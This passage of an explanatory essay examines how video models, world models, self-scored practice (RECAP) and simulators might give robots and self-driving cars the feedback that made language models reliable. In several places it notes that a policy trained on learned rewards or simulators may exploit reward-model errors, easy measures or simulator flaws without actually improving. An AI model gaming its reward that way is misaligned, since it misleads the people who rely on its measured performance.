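Levine, who argued that substitutes for real robot data limit what a robot can learn, offered an explanation in his June 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a wall.

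Language models learn by a simple method and end up with abilities that resemble those of the human mind. The essay considers whether this suggests that the mind learns by a similar method, much as scientists accept Hooke's law for springs because it is simple and predicts well. If it did, the same method should also work on video, since people learn a lot by watching the world.

Levine's alternative starts from the fact that text records the results of human thought. Someone who writes "the car was here before the rain, because the ground under it is dry" has already noticed the relevant detail and drawn the conclusion. A model that learns to predict such sentences can learn this reasoning without discovering it from experience. Levine calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", and the result is a crude copy of some of what people do when they think.

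Video offers no such shortcut, in his view, because it records the world but not people's thinking about it. A film of the parked car shows the dry ground, but also every leaf on the tree behind it. In the interview with Patel, Levine imagined a camera pointing out of a window. A model could improve its predictions by learning how crowds behave or how ice particles move in clouds, but even great progress on the clouds would not help it predict the pedestrians. He said text has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about".

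A small calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose training minimises the average squared error over the 921,600 pixels of a 1280 × 720 frame, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A ball 30 pixels wide covers about 700 pixels, so putting it in the wrong place makes about 1,400 pixels wrong. If the ball and the background differ in brightness by 0.5, the error is

0.5² × 1,400 / 921,600 ≈ 0.0004

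Making the whole frame too bright by 0.02 produces the same error, since 0.02² = 0.0004. A viewer would hardly notice the extra brightness, but the ball's position may be the most important thing in the video. Real generators predict a compressed version of the picture, so the numbers differ, but the error still depends on how much of the picture changes, regardless of how much the change matters.

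Levine still thinks video can be useful. He compares a video model to someone who watches sports recordings for a year and only then learns that they will have to play tennis. A person who knew this from the start would get more from the same recordings. Levine expects that having a job to do will give a robot the focus that a pure video model lacks.

### Veo 3's untrained abilities

Three months after the essay, researchers at Google DeepMind published evidence that video prediction was starting to produce general abilities after all. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on tasks it had not been trained to do.

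Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame, along with a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second video as its answer. For a maze, the picture showed a red circle at the start and a green one at the end, and the instruction described the red circle sliding along the white path to the green one. They compare the sequence of frames to the written reasoning of a language model and call it a "chain of frames".

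The researchers generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks, from removing blur to rolling a burrito, and judged for themselves how many succeeded. They took any success as a sign that the model had the ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it was reliable. They measured seven other tasks more strictly, with up to ten attempts per problem. The results below count the best of ten.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
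|---|---|---|
| Outlining the edges in a photograph | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Colouring each object separately | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana |
| Lining up the right number of animals | up to 93% | about chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Veo improved quickly, since Google released Veo 2 and Veo 3 only about three months apart. But scoring the model on the best of ten attempts overstates its ability when nobody could pick out the best one without already knowing the answer. The score for colouring objects even uses the best single frame from any of the ten videos.

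For mazes, by contrast, a program can check the path. If all the mazes were equally hard, a 78% success rate within ten attempts would imply about 14% per attempt, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. At that rate, 91% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one correct path, so reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used would have plenty of successes to learn from. Wiedemer and colleagues also expect training with automatic checks to improve Veo 3, which they compare to a language model before post-training.

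More attempts would not fix every weakness. On visual analogies, where the model has to work out how one object changed and apply the same change to another, Veo 3 could handle changes of colour and size, but it did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations, which suggests a systematic mistake. It also failed to show how to fold laundry or how to get a sofa through a small door. On symmetry puzzles, the wording of the prompt changed its success rate on the first attempt by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns.

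*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) also tests Veo 3, covering 12 kinds of reasoning. It reports promising results on keeping a scene spatially coherent over a short time, which is a much more modest ability than general reasoning.

### Tests of physical understanding

A drawn maze involves little physics. If models learn anything from video that they can't learn from text, it should be how objects move. Several tests measure directly how well they have learned this.

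The best-known test is Physics-IQ, a set of 66 real experiments, such as falling dominoes, each filmed from three angles. The model usually receives a picture from just before the main event and a description of the set-up, and generates the next five seconds. The experimenters filmed everything twice, because even a careful repetition never looks exactly the same. *GEOPHYS* (2026) explains that a score of 100% means the generated video is as close to the real one as the second take is, and 0% means it has no overlap with the real one.

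Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the test and found that 69 of its 198 descriptions were unclear or wrong, and that 59 recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In their corrected version, the score for each video is

score = ¼ × [ S/S′ + T/T′ + W/W′ + E′/E ]

S measures how well the generated video matches the first take in where things move, T in where and when they move, and W in where and how much they move. E is the mean squared error of the pixels. The marked letters are the same measures for the second take, and each ratio is capped at 1.

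Six generators scored between 25.3 (P-Video) and 34.8 (Grok Imagine Video) out of 100. These low scores may have causes other than poor knowledge of physics. Clearer instructions doubled Sora 2's score on the original scale, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the model stopped moving the camera. OpenAI's service also changed over time. A single run in October 2025, soon after Sora 2's release, had scored 42.8 with the original instructions. The test can also penalise a video that shows a different but physically possible outcome.

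*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking generated videos against physical laws instead of recordings. For a ball thrown at 45° with speed v, the maximum height is H = v²/(4g) and the distance is R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so H/R is always ¼. A program can check this ratio by measuring both lengths in pixels, without knowing v, g or the scale of the video.

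The test, published in October 2026, has 40 tasks of this kind. Keeping objects consistent and visible counts for 15% of a video's score and obeying the physical law counts for 85%, but the physics part counts only if the consistency part is good enough. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the best average of the eight generators, at 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 at 54.9. Artificial videos constructed to obey the laws scored 97.5 on the physics part, so the measurements work well on simple animations.

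The models did best where the final state looks much the same in every example. All eight scored above 93 on connected vessels, in which water settles at the same level on both sides. They averaged only 26.6 on free fall, although it is one of the most common events in video. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, which is worth 12 to 15 points, so the physics part must have averaged about 14 to 17 out of 100. The balls fell, but the distance they fell did not grow with the square of the time.

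No model scored any physics points on a test with a stone inside a floating ice cube. When the ice melts, the water level should drop slightly, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while the ice holds it up but only its own volume once it sinks. Few people would predict this from having watched ice melt, and those who get it right usually know Archimedes' principle.

These numbers are rough. The program's ranking of two videos matched a human rater's in 52% of cases, counting ties, and two human raters' rankings matched in only 57%. *PhyGround* (2026), which relies on human judgments for 13 physical laws, also warns that bias and fatigue can distort such ratings. AI judges have trouble with physics too. In a test cited by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 64.6% of questions about the physics of videos, compared with 88.4% of questions about the objects in them.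 Developers have post-trained image generators on preferences, but to improve a video generator's physics, they would therefore do better to base rewards on measurements where possible.

Neither Physics-IQ Verified nor the newer test includes Veo 3, so the maze and physics results come from different models. The results are still compatible, because a generator can learn what usually happens in a scene, and even plan a short path through it, without learning the rule that determines how fast things move.

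### The contribution of language

Video generators also learn from a lot of text, which makes it harder to attribute their abilities to video. Ethan He, who worked on NVIDIA's Cosmos video models and led development of Grok Imagine at xAI, describes the process in Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*.

Videos on the internet rarely have useful descriptions. A film of mountains may be titled "I'm so happy today". Developers therefore use a vision-language model to write captions. Before such models existed, people had to write the captions, and the Cosmos team asked for enough detail that a blind person could picture the video. Developers usually train an image generator first, because a generator needs a billion captioned examples to learn what people's words mean, and training on that many images costs much less than training on that many videos.

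Captions change what the model has to learn. Training on video alone raises the probability the model assigns to real videos, p(video), while training with captions mainly raises p(video | caption). If the caption mentions that a vase shatters, the model has to generate a shattering vase but does not have to predict that it will shatter. This may be one reason why video generators produce convincing events but still get the outcome of an experiment wrong when the description doesn't state it.

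Language also plays a role when someone uses the model, because Google's service has a language model rewrite the instructions for Veo 3. Wiedemer and colleagues think that this language model, not the video generator, probably solved their Sudoku puzzles. To check whether a language model could also explain their other results, they gave the pictures for the mazes, the symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images. It could not solve them reliably. When they gave it the mazes as text, Gemini beat Veo 3 on small ones but did worse on 9 × 9 ones. The video model itself therefore seems able to find a path through a pictured maze.

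Other successes are harder to interpret. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* rewrote the reasoning needed to solve each problem as instructions for a video, so a model that follows them may be illustrating reasoning that a person has already done.

Ethan He, an experienced developer, thinks video models get their intelligence mainly from language models, not from video. Confirming this would take an experiment, such as training the same generator with and without captions and comparing the two versions on mazes and falling balls.

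### Changing what the model predicts

If predicting every pixel wastes effort on clouds and leaves, one solution is to predict something more abstract. V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's former employer Meta, does this. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts of a video into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the content. A second network, the predictor, uses them to guess the features of parts that the training program has hidden. Training reduces

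error = | predictor(features of the visible parts) − features of the hidden parts |

The model predicts the features of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. If the exact flutter of a leaf is unpredictable, the encoder can reduce the error by leaving it out of the features. But the encoder could also reduce the error by leaving out everything, because constant features are perfectly predictable. To prevent this, a slowly changing copy of the encoder computes the features to be predicted, and the training program does not adjust this copy directly to reduce the error.

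Researchers can test what a pretrained model's features contain by training a small classifier on them. *World Models* reports 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements such as pushing or lifting an object. On recordings of people cooking, the correct next action was among the model's top five predictions about 40% of the time.

A robot has to predict the effects of its own actions, and ordinary video does not show them. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a second stage of training on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, compared with about a million hours of video in pretraining. The adapted model predicts how the features will change after a given movement. To choose an action, the system compares many possible sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted result has features closest to those of a picture of the goal. The robot makes the first movement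 in that sequence, and then the system plans again.

This was enough for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to grasp and move objects, with no training on the specific tasks and no reward. It is a good example of how the two-stage recipe can require much less robot data than training a policy from scratch. However, a person had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals. The planner also cannot use anything that the features leave out, and easily predicted details are not always important. For example, a slight slip in the grip matters more than a reflection on a table, but the reflection may be easier to predict.

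Probabilistic Structure Integration (PSI) keeps the detailed prediction but adds more useful things to predict. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) describes a model that predicts tokens of video in any order, much as a language model predicts words. Researchers can extract information from it by changing its input. If they make a small mark on an object and have the model predict the next frame, the predicted position of the mark shows how that point is moving. If they shift one patch of the picture, the patches that move with it probably belong to the same object. PSI turns these results into new kinds of token and trains the model on them together with the video, so the model learns to predict movement and depth explicitly without anyone labeling them by hand. Trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of internet video, the model matched or beat the best existing methods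 at estimating movement between frames.

In November 2026, *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction*, from Stanford's NeuroAI Lab, extended the method to robots with PsiBorg, which adds actions as one more kind of token. The training data combined internet video, video of many kinds of robot, and recordings from one type of two-armed robot that include its commands.

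PsiBorg receives the current picture and a picture of the goal. It first predicts Δt, the time needed to reach the goal, and then the next movements:

p(Δt | now, goal), then p(actions | now, goal, Δt)

PsiBorg's actions were much more accurate when it predicted the time first than when it used the goal picture alone. The same model can also simulate the result of a movement or judge how far a task has progressed, depending on which tokens it receives and which it has to fill in. The design is interesting, but there is little evidence so far about how well it works. NeuroAI Lab shows videos of the robot handling objects that were not in its training data, without giving success rates, and has not released the paper, code or model yet.

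### How well Levine's premises hold up

The premise about text is the strongest. It explains why a model can learn to reason from written words alone, and why video models do better when a person or a language model has put part of the reasoning into words. But copying human thought doesn't fully explain what language models do. DeepSeek's model learned to check and revise its work from rewards for correct answers, without any examples of checking or revising.

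Video records human choices as well as the physical world. People choose where to point the camera, and much of what they film is other people doing things on purpose. Veo 3 was better at separating objects when the instruction asked for a green background (0.74) than a white one (0.66). Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this is because film-makers so often use green screens, in which case the model learned a human working habit from video.

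Levine's conclusion that video prediction had not produced comparable abilities was fair in June 2025. Veo 3's maze results have since weakened it, although the gap with language models remains very large. His deeper point, that a model does not learn which parts of a scene matter by predicting it, has held up better. Eight video generators, presumably trained on many clips of falling objects, still got the timing of the falls wrong. V-JEPA 2 and PsiBorg became useful for robots only after developers added recordings of actions and a picture of the goal, which provide roughly the focus that Levine thought a robot would.

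## Learning correctness by trial in robots and cars

A robot can learn a task from recordings and still be unreliable. *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of a robot model, says that it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time by imitating demonstrations, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Language model developers use reinforcement learning to close a similar gap in mathematics and programming. Robot developers can do the same only if the premise about feedback holds.

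### What an attempt costs

Feedback on text is easy to collect in large amounts because a program can restart a mathematics problem instantly and check the answer exactly, and a developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once. DeepSeek collected about 5.3 million scored attempts this way.

When a robot learns to fold shirts, somebody has to reset and judge every attempt, and running attempts in parallel means buying more robots. At one minute per attempt, one robot would need about 694 days without a break to make a million attempts. Matching DeepSeek's total number of attempts would take it about ten years. A hundred robots could make a million attempts in a week, but only with enough people to reset them.

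Robots also badly need practice, because their mistakes compound. A gripper that closes slightly off-centre leaves the shirt in a position that wasn't in any demonstration, where the policy is more likely to make a bigger mistake. A robot with a 1% chance each second of making a mistake it cannot recover from will complete a five-minute task only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If practice reduces that chance to 0.1%, the robot will succeed about 74% of the time.

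Physical Intelligence says this is a much smaller problem for language models, which produce a fixed output. It still affects them to some degree, though. Vedder points out that chat models trained by imitation used to treat their own earlier wrong answers as evidence, and credits reinforcement learning with mostly ending this.

### Robots that score their own practice

If people cannot watch every attempt, a model might evaluate the attempts instead. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues built such an evaluator at Google DeepMind from PaLI, a model with 3 billion weights pretrained on images and text (*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, 2025).

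They first fine-tuned PaLI on robot demonstrations to predict both the next action, as in ordinary imitation, and how many time steps remained until the robot would reach its goal. The model made the second prediction from the current camera image and the goal. Every successful recording shows the correct number of remaining steps, so nobody has to label anything.

Let d(o, g) be the average number of steps the model predicts from an observation o to a goal g. The reward for an action is the reduction in that number:

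reward = d(o before, g) − d(o after, g)

If the model predicts 40 steps remaining before a push and 37 after it, the robot earns 3 points. If the robot drops a part and the prediction jumps from 40 to 90, the robot loses 50 points. The same prediction determines when to stop, because an attempt counts as a success once the predicted number of remaining steps is close to zero. The robot then practises, and training makes actions that led to more progress more likely. A frozen copy of the model does the scoring, so the scoring stays the same while the robot learns.

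The main test used robot arms that push coloured blocks around a table, following written instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". In simulation, practising for 10% of the original robot time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

On real robots, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from about 63% to 87% or 88%. One person could look after three or four robots, stepping in mainly when a block fell off the table. A policy trained on 20% of the demonstrations plus this practice did far better than one trained on 80% of the demonstrations without practice.

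The team also tested whether pretraining the reward model on web data helped. They started every policy from PaLI, because other starting points did much worse at imitation, and varied only the reward model. When demonstrations were scarce, a reward model that started from random weights gave little useful guidance. One built from a vision model and a language model that had been pretrained separately did better, and one built from PaLI did best. With 20% of the demonstrations, PaLI's rewards produced a better policy than the separately pretrained model's rewards did with 80%.

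This is good evidence that pretraining can supply part of the feedback as well as part of the skill. A model that has seen many pictures and descriptions is better at recognising progress, even in a new task. In another experiment, the team replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in the robot data. Eight hours of practice on two robots raised success from about 63% to 85%. The robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips, which kept it from spinning.

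But a reward based on camera images can only reflect what the cameras show. When the task was to push a peg fully into a socket, the images didn't show whether the peg had reached the end, so Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a bonus from the simulator, which had that information. A real workshop would need a sensor or a person to provide it. The reward is also a prediction rather than an exact check, so longer practice could lead to reward hacking, as it does with reward models for text.

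### How RECAP works

Pushing blocks is much simpler than the work people want robots to do. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Their method, RECAP, builds on Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action models and can learn from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

RECAP first trains a value function, a separate network that uses the scene and the instruction to predict how the task will go. During training, the robot loses one point for each time step. Success brings no further penalty, while failure brings a large one. The value V of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps the robot still needs, or a very low number if it is likely to fail.

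The next step is to work out whether each action was better or worse than expected. The measure is the advantage:

A = (points over the next N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose a robot is about to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. For simplicity, this example counts time in seconds. The value function predicts 60 more seconds of work. Two seconds later the robot has a crooked grip, and the prediction has risen to 75. The advantage is −2 − 75 + 60 = −17. If a good grip had brought the prediction down to 50, the advantage would have been −2 − 50 + 60 = +8. The bad grip gets a negative score immediately, although the robot may not fail until it tries to insert the portafilter much later. In text, DeepSeek's method could use one score for a whole answer because it had so many answers to compare.

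RECAP then converts the advantage into a written label. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get "Advantage: positive" and the others get "Advantage: negative". As with the quality ratings in π0.7's prompts, the policy trains on both good and bad examples, with the label as part of its input. During deployment, the label is always positive.

This is close to the reweighting formula for post-training, in which the ideal new model multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. By Bayes' rule,

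p(action | scene, positive) = p(action | scene) × p(positive | action, scene) / p(positive | scene)

The first factor on the right is the old policy. The second is the multiplier, which is larger for actions that tend to earn a positive label. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Asking for positive actions therefore samples from a reweighted version of the old policy without computing likelihoods, which is hard to do for a policy that uses flow matching.

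For example, suppose 20% of a robot's grips are good, and the value function labels 90% of good grips and 10% of poor ones positive. Then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of all grips are labeled positive, and 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, of those are good. Asking for positive actions should therefore raise the share of good grips from 20% to about 69%.

Labelling only approximates the original formula. A label with two settings treats a slightly better action the same as a much better one, whereas the exponential multiplier favours the much better one. The value function can also be wrong, and the network may not learn the labelled distribution perfectly. Reweighting still cannot make a grip common if it never occurs in the data.

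RECAP deals with coverage by starting from a capable policy. The company pretrains the model on tens of thousands of hours of advantage-labeled demonstrations from many robots, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of the target task. The robot then makes a batch of attempts, and people mark each one as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover.

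These corrections always receive the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators do not always act optimally, but find corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it would not find by itself. The team then retrains both networks on all the data for the task, starting each time from the pretrained versions because continuing from the latest ones could let errors build up over several rounds.

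### What practice added

Comparing the finished model with an earlier version, fine-tuned on demonstrations but not yet trained on its own attempts, isolates the effect of practice. For espresso and a varied set of laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded nearly every time, but practice made it considerably faster. The finished model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. It also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break.

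Several smaller experiments show how much practice this took. Each had two rounds.

| Task | Practice in each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round; 50% more completions per hour after two |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling the box; completions per hour dropped in the first round, then doubled in the second |
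| Folding a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed |

The box robot needed 1,920 attempts, compared with millions for DeepSeek's language model. At a limit of ten minutes per attempt, that is at most 320 hours of robot time, not counting resets. Training also took little computing, an average of about 200 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip per round. A robot that starts with a good policy and gets feedback on each action can therefore learn from far fewer than a million attempts. But the robot improved at only one task, whereas DeepSeek's training improved its model's reasoning across mathematics, programming and logic.

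Corrections accounted for only part of the improvement. On T-shirts and shorts, a version that learned from demonstrations and corrections but not from the robot's independent attempts did worse than the full method. Amin and colleagues say that the balance between corrections and independent attempts varies by task, and that using both generally works best.

They also compared RECAP with two established ways of learning from the same data. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates better actions more strongly and largely ignores the rest, succeeded fairly often, but the robot worked slowly. The second method was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adapted to work without exact likelihoods. It was stable only when the team allowed very small changes to the policy, and it did only slightly better than fine-tuning. These results support RECAP's use of bad attempts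 as labelled examples, although the comparison covers only one laundry task.

The company ran these tests itself, in the same settings where the robots had practised. People still had to judge the results, reset the scene and provide corrections. RECAP therefore makes it practical to collect feedback for a valuable, repetitive job, but not for every job a household might want done.

Some commercial robots work without this stage. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes a warehouse robot from the company Ultra that packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, using a predecessor of the RECAP model with only supervised fine-tuning. Remote operators handled the rest, and their interventions became training data for the next version. At Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots, adding Weave's recordings to pretraining halved the number of interventions per load. More imitation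 data from real work can still bring large improvements, and companies can earn money from a robot while people correct it.

### Vedder's case for simulators

Vedder doubts that this approach will scale, because people would have to correct a robot on every new task until it became reliable. Vedder thinks robot models are still at the imitation stage and need the large-scale reinforcement learning that made language models more reliable.

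Vedder argues with "a high degree of confidence" that the winning method will be to reconstruct real scenes in a traditional simulator, train a policy there, and transfer it to real robots. A traditional simulator calculates movement from the laws of physics instead of learning to predict what happens next, as a video model does, so it avoids some of the errors that video models make about falling objects.

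A simulator would restore most of the advantages of text. The program can return every object to its starting place instantly. It stores each object's exact position, so it can check whether a cup is on the shelf without a camera or a person. Developers can run thousands of copies without wearing out equipment or hurting anyone.

Simulation has already worked well for walking. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, recounts that Figure trained a humanoid robot in simulation on what the company called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours, and that the real robot then walked with no further changes. Like Goldberg, Lee finds that simulation works less well for many other tasks.

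Businesses are also investing in Vedder's approach. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announces that the company has acquired SceniX, which turns real robots, rooms and interactions into simulations for training and testing. The company has a good reason to try this, since one physical task can become many variations, but the announcement is not evidence that the resulting robots are reliable.

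### The problem of contact

The difficulty is that a simulator only approximates reality. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the gap as a mismatch between two functions. From the same situation x and the same command u,

next x in simulation = f_sim(x, u, e)

next x in reality = f_real(x, u)

where e stands for the simulator's settings, such as the mass of an object. A policy trained in simulation learns to control f_sim. If training goes on for long enough, it may also learn to exploit the differences, for example by relying on a grip that holds only because the simulated friction is too high. This is much like the way a policy exploits the errors of a reward model.

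A common remedy, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's settings during training. A policy that can lift simulated cups across a wide range of weights and frictions can probably lift a real one too. This helps less when the simulator leaves out something important, such as the way a sponge deforms.

Contact is especially difficult because a small error in position can cause a large error in force. For a simple spring, force equals stiffness times compression. Suppose a robot's policy lowers the gripper to a table's estimated height, but the table is actually 6 millimetres higher. If the gripper and table together have a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the gripper presses with a force of 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram object. With a soft gripper and a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the force is only 3 newtons.

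An experiment with a real robot shows the same problem. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, describes a policy trained in simulation, using domain randomisation and other standard techniques, to pick up objects. When the real table was 6 millimetres too high, a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts, and 53.3% triggered a safety stop. A flexible gripper, which was not part of the simulation, raised the lifting rate to 63.3% and reduced safety stops to 16.7%.

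The result supports both sides. An error smaller than the width of a pencil made a carefully trained policy fail more than half the time. But better hardware recovered much of the lost performance without any improvement to the simulator, so Vedder's approach may not need perfectly simulated physics. Still, lifting an object 63% of the time is far from the reliability that reinforcement learning is supposed to provide.

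A mixture of simulated and real practice seems more promising than either alone. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested transfer from real robots to a simulator, rather than the reverse, because it made the experiments easier. A policy trained on real block-pushing succeeded only about 22% of the time in simulation. After practicing there for 3% more episodes, it reached about 59%, as good as a policy trained on 80% of the simulator's own demonstrations. The researchers expect transfer from simulation to reality to work similarly. If it does, a robot could do most of its practice in a simulator, then correct the remaining errors with a short period of real practice.

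Training in reconstructed scenes would probably work best for moving around, reaching and planning, where small errors in force matter little. Robots may have to learn tasks like plugging in a cable or kneading dough mostly through real practice. Robots trained that way with RECAP already handle cloth, cardboard and liquids, and nobody has yet shown equally broad results from reconstructed scenes alone.

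### Driving as the intermediate case

The recipe is easier to apply to cars than to household robots. Many people drive for hours every week, and a car with sensors can record what is on the road along with the driver's actions, which ordinary video lacks. A driving simulator can also be useful without modelling the forces in a grasp, because a car's main task is to avoid touching things. Simulating how other people on the road will react is harder.

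#### Pretraining on recorded driving

The robotaxi company Waymo tested whether scaling works for driving as it does for text. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received a map, the state of the traffic lights and five seconds of movement by nearby road users. It then predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight of them, one token at a time, as a language model predicts words.

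The prediction error followed a power law in computing power C, plus a constant that more computing would not remove:

L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

where b is negative. With ten times the computing power, the best use of it was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving needs more data relative to model size because unusual manoeuvres are rare. A small model is also convenient, since it has to run inside a car.

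Models with lower prediction error also drove better in simulation. After brief fine-tuning to follow a route, the models drove for 30 seconds at a time among both recorded and reacting traffic. The number of failures fell as pretraining computation increased, following a power law. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The measure therefore partly reflects how closely a model resembles a person, which is what imitation trains for.

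Comparisons between different systems are less encouraging. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects results from two tests. In the first version of NAVSIM, a model plans once from a recorded scene and nothing reacts to it. In Bench2Drive, the model drives continuously among simulated traffic that does react. EvaDrive scored higher than AutoVLA on NAVSIM, 94.9 to 89.1, but completed only 40% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with AutoVLA's 58%. These results need not contradict those of Baniodeh and colleagues, who changed only the scale of one design, whereas EvaDrive and AutoVLA differ in many ways.

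#### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Cars trained by imitation make the same compounding errors as robots. A car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane soon reaches positions that rarely appear in recordings of good drivers. Replaying old recordings does not help much, because the other cars in them do not react to the car being trained. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo compares this to stepping into a video, and says that simulated traffic must react for reinforcement learning to work.

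Rewards are easier to compute for driving than for housework. A simulator can detect a collision, a departure from the road, hard braking or a lack of progress. A rule for judging whether a driver gave way at the right moment is harder to write. Developers usually combine several measures with hand-chosen weights. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may raise its total reward by exploiting an easy measure without driving better.

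Coverage is a practical problem here too. A policy trained by imitation stays close to what people did, so all its attempts at a scene may be nearly identical. If they all earn the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal for methods like DeepSeek's. Yang and colleagues describe systems that address this by making the policy propose attempts with different intentions, which produces different manoeuvres within the group. Ordinary traffic is often too easy to be informative, and the dangerous scenes that would be more useful for training are rare in recordings.

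Developers can now build simulators from real recordings, as Vedder recommends for robots. In a 2026 competition using NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, *AXE* (2026) first trained a model to imitate real driving and then applied PPO in reconstructed scenes. A collision or a departure from the road ended the attempt immediately. Rendering realistic images took so much computation that the team let the model act only twice per simulated second instead of ten times.

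Another entry suggests that the right corrections can matter more than a lot of practice. *Lao Siji* (2026) began with a driver-assistance model that could keep its lane and follow another car but could not turn at junctions. Most of its failures came from steering, so the team trained it on examples of correcting its own sideways errors. The last stage took about one hour on a single graphics chip, and the model finished third in the competition. Without the self-correction examples, most of the gain disappeared, and longer training did not measurably help. RECAP benefits in a similar way from showing a robot how to recover from its own mistakes, although the corrections in *Lao Siji* took place in simulation.

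Other developers are changing what the simulator has to do. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning inside a learned model of the road, which predicts what will follow from the car's planned path. *DriveZero* (2026) learns driving behaviour by reinforcement learning in a simulator without realistic images, then trains a camera-based model to reproduce the resulting paths.

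Driving models improve with more practice scenes, but the gains level off. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests in simulated traffic of models trained on increasing numbers of scenes, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning. Both kinds improved predictably, but the imitation models approached a plateau at about 20,000 scenes, and the reinforcement learning models had nearly stopped improving by 10,000. These were research models in one simulator, so the plateau may not apply to Waymo's much larger systems.

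#### On public roads

Waymo has applied much of this recipe commercially. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes how Waymo adapts one large pretrained model into a driver, a simulator and a critic that evaluates driving. Waymo then trains smaller models to imitate these large ones, which are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles. According to Waymo (2026), its system had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds by February 2026. By August, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver.

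Companies still have to show that success in simulation predicts success on the road. Waabi, another self-driving company, compares how its system drives in matching real and simulated situations, and it reports a "realism score" of 99.7%. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, says in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that companies should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it. Waabi designed the score itself, and the average could be high even if the simulator is unrealistic in rare situations.

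Rare situations caused Waymo's most serious recent setback. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned its driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones, calling the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a robotics newsletter, the company had already paused these rides in May, recalled its software and resumed in July after a fix, but the incursions continued. Waymo said that nobody was hurt.

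The recordings in Waymo's 2025 scaling study already included construction zones, so a complete lack of examples is an unlikely explanation. The public reports do not establish whether the fault lay in the data, the simulator, the reward or some other part of the system. Even with abundant recordings, reactive simulators and an automatic critic, Waymo apparently could not tell in July that its fix was inadequate. There is now enough feedback to train a capable driver, but it is still hardest to get in the cases that matter most for safety.

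## When the first stage can be skipped

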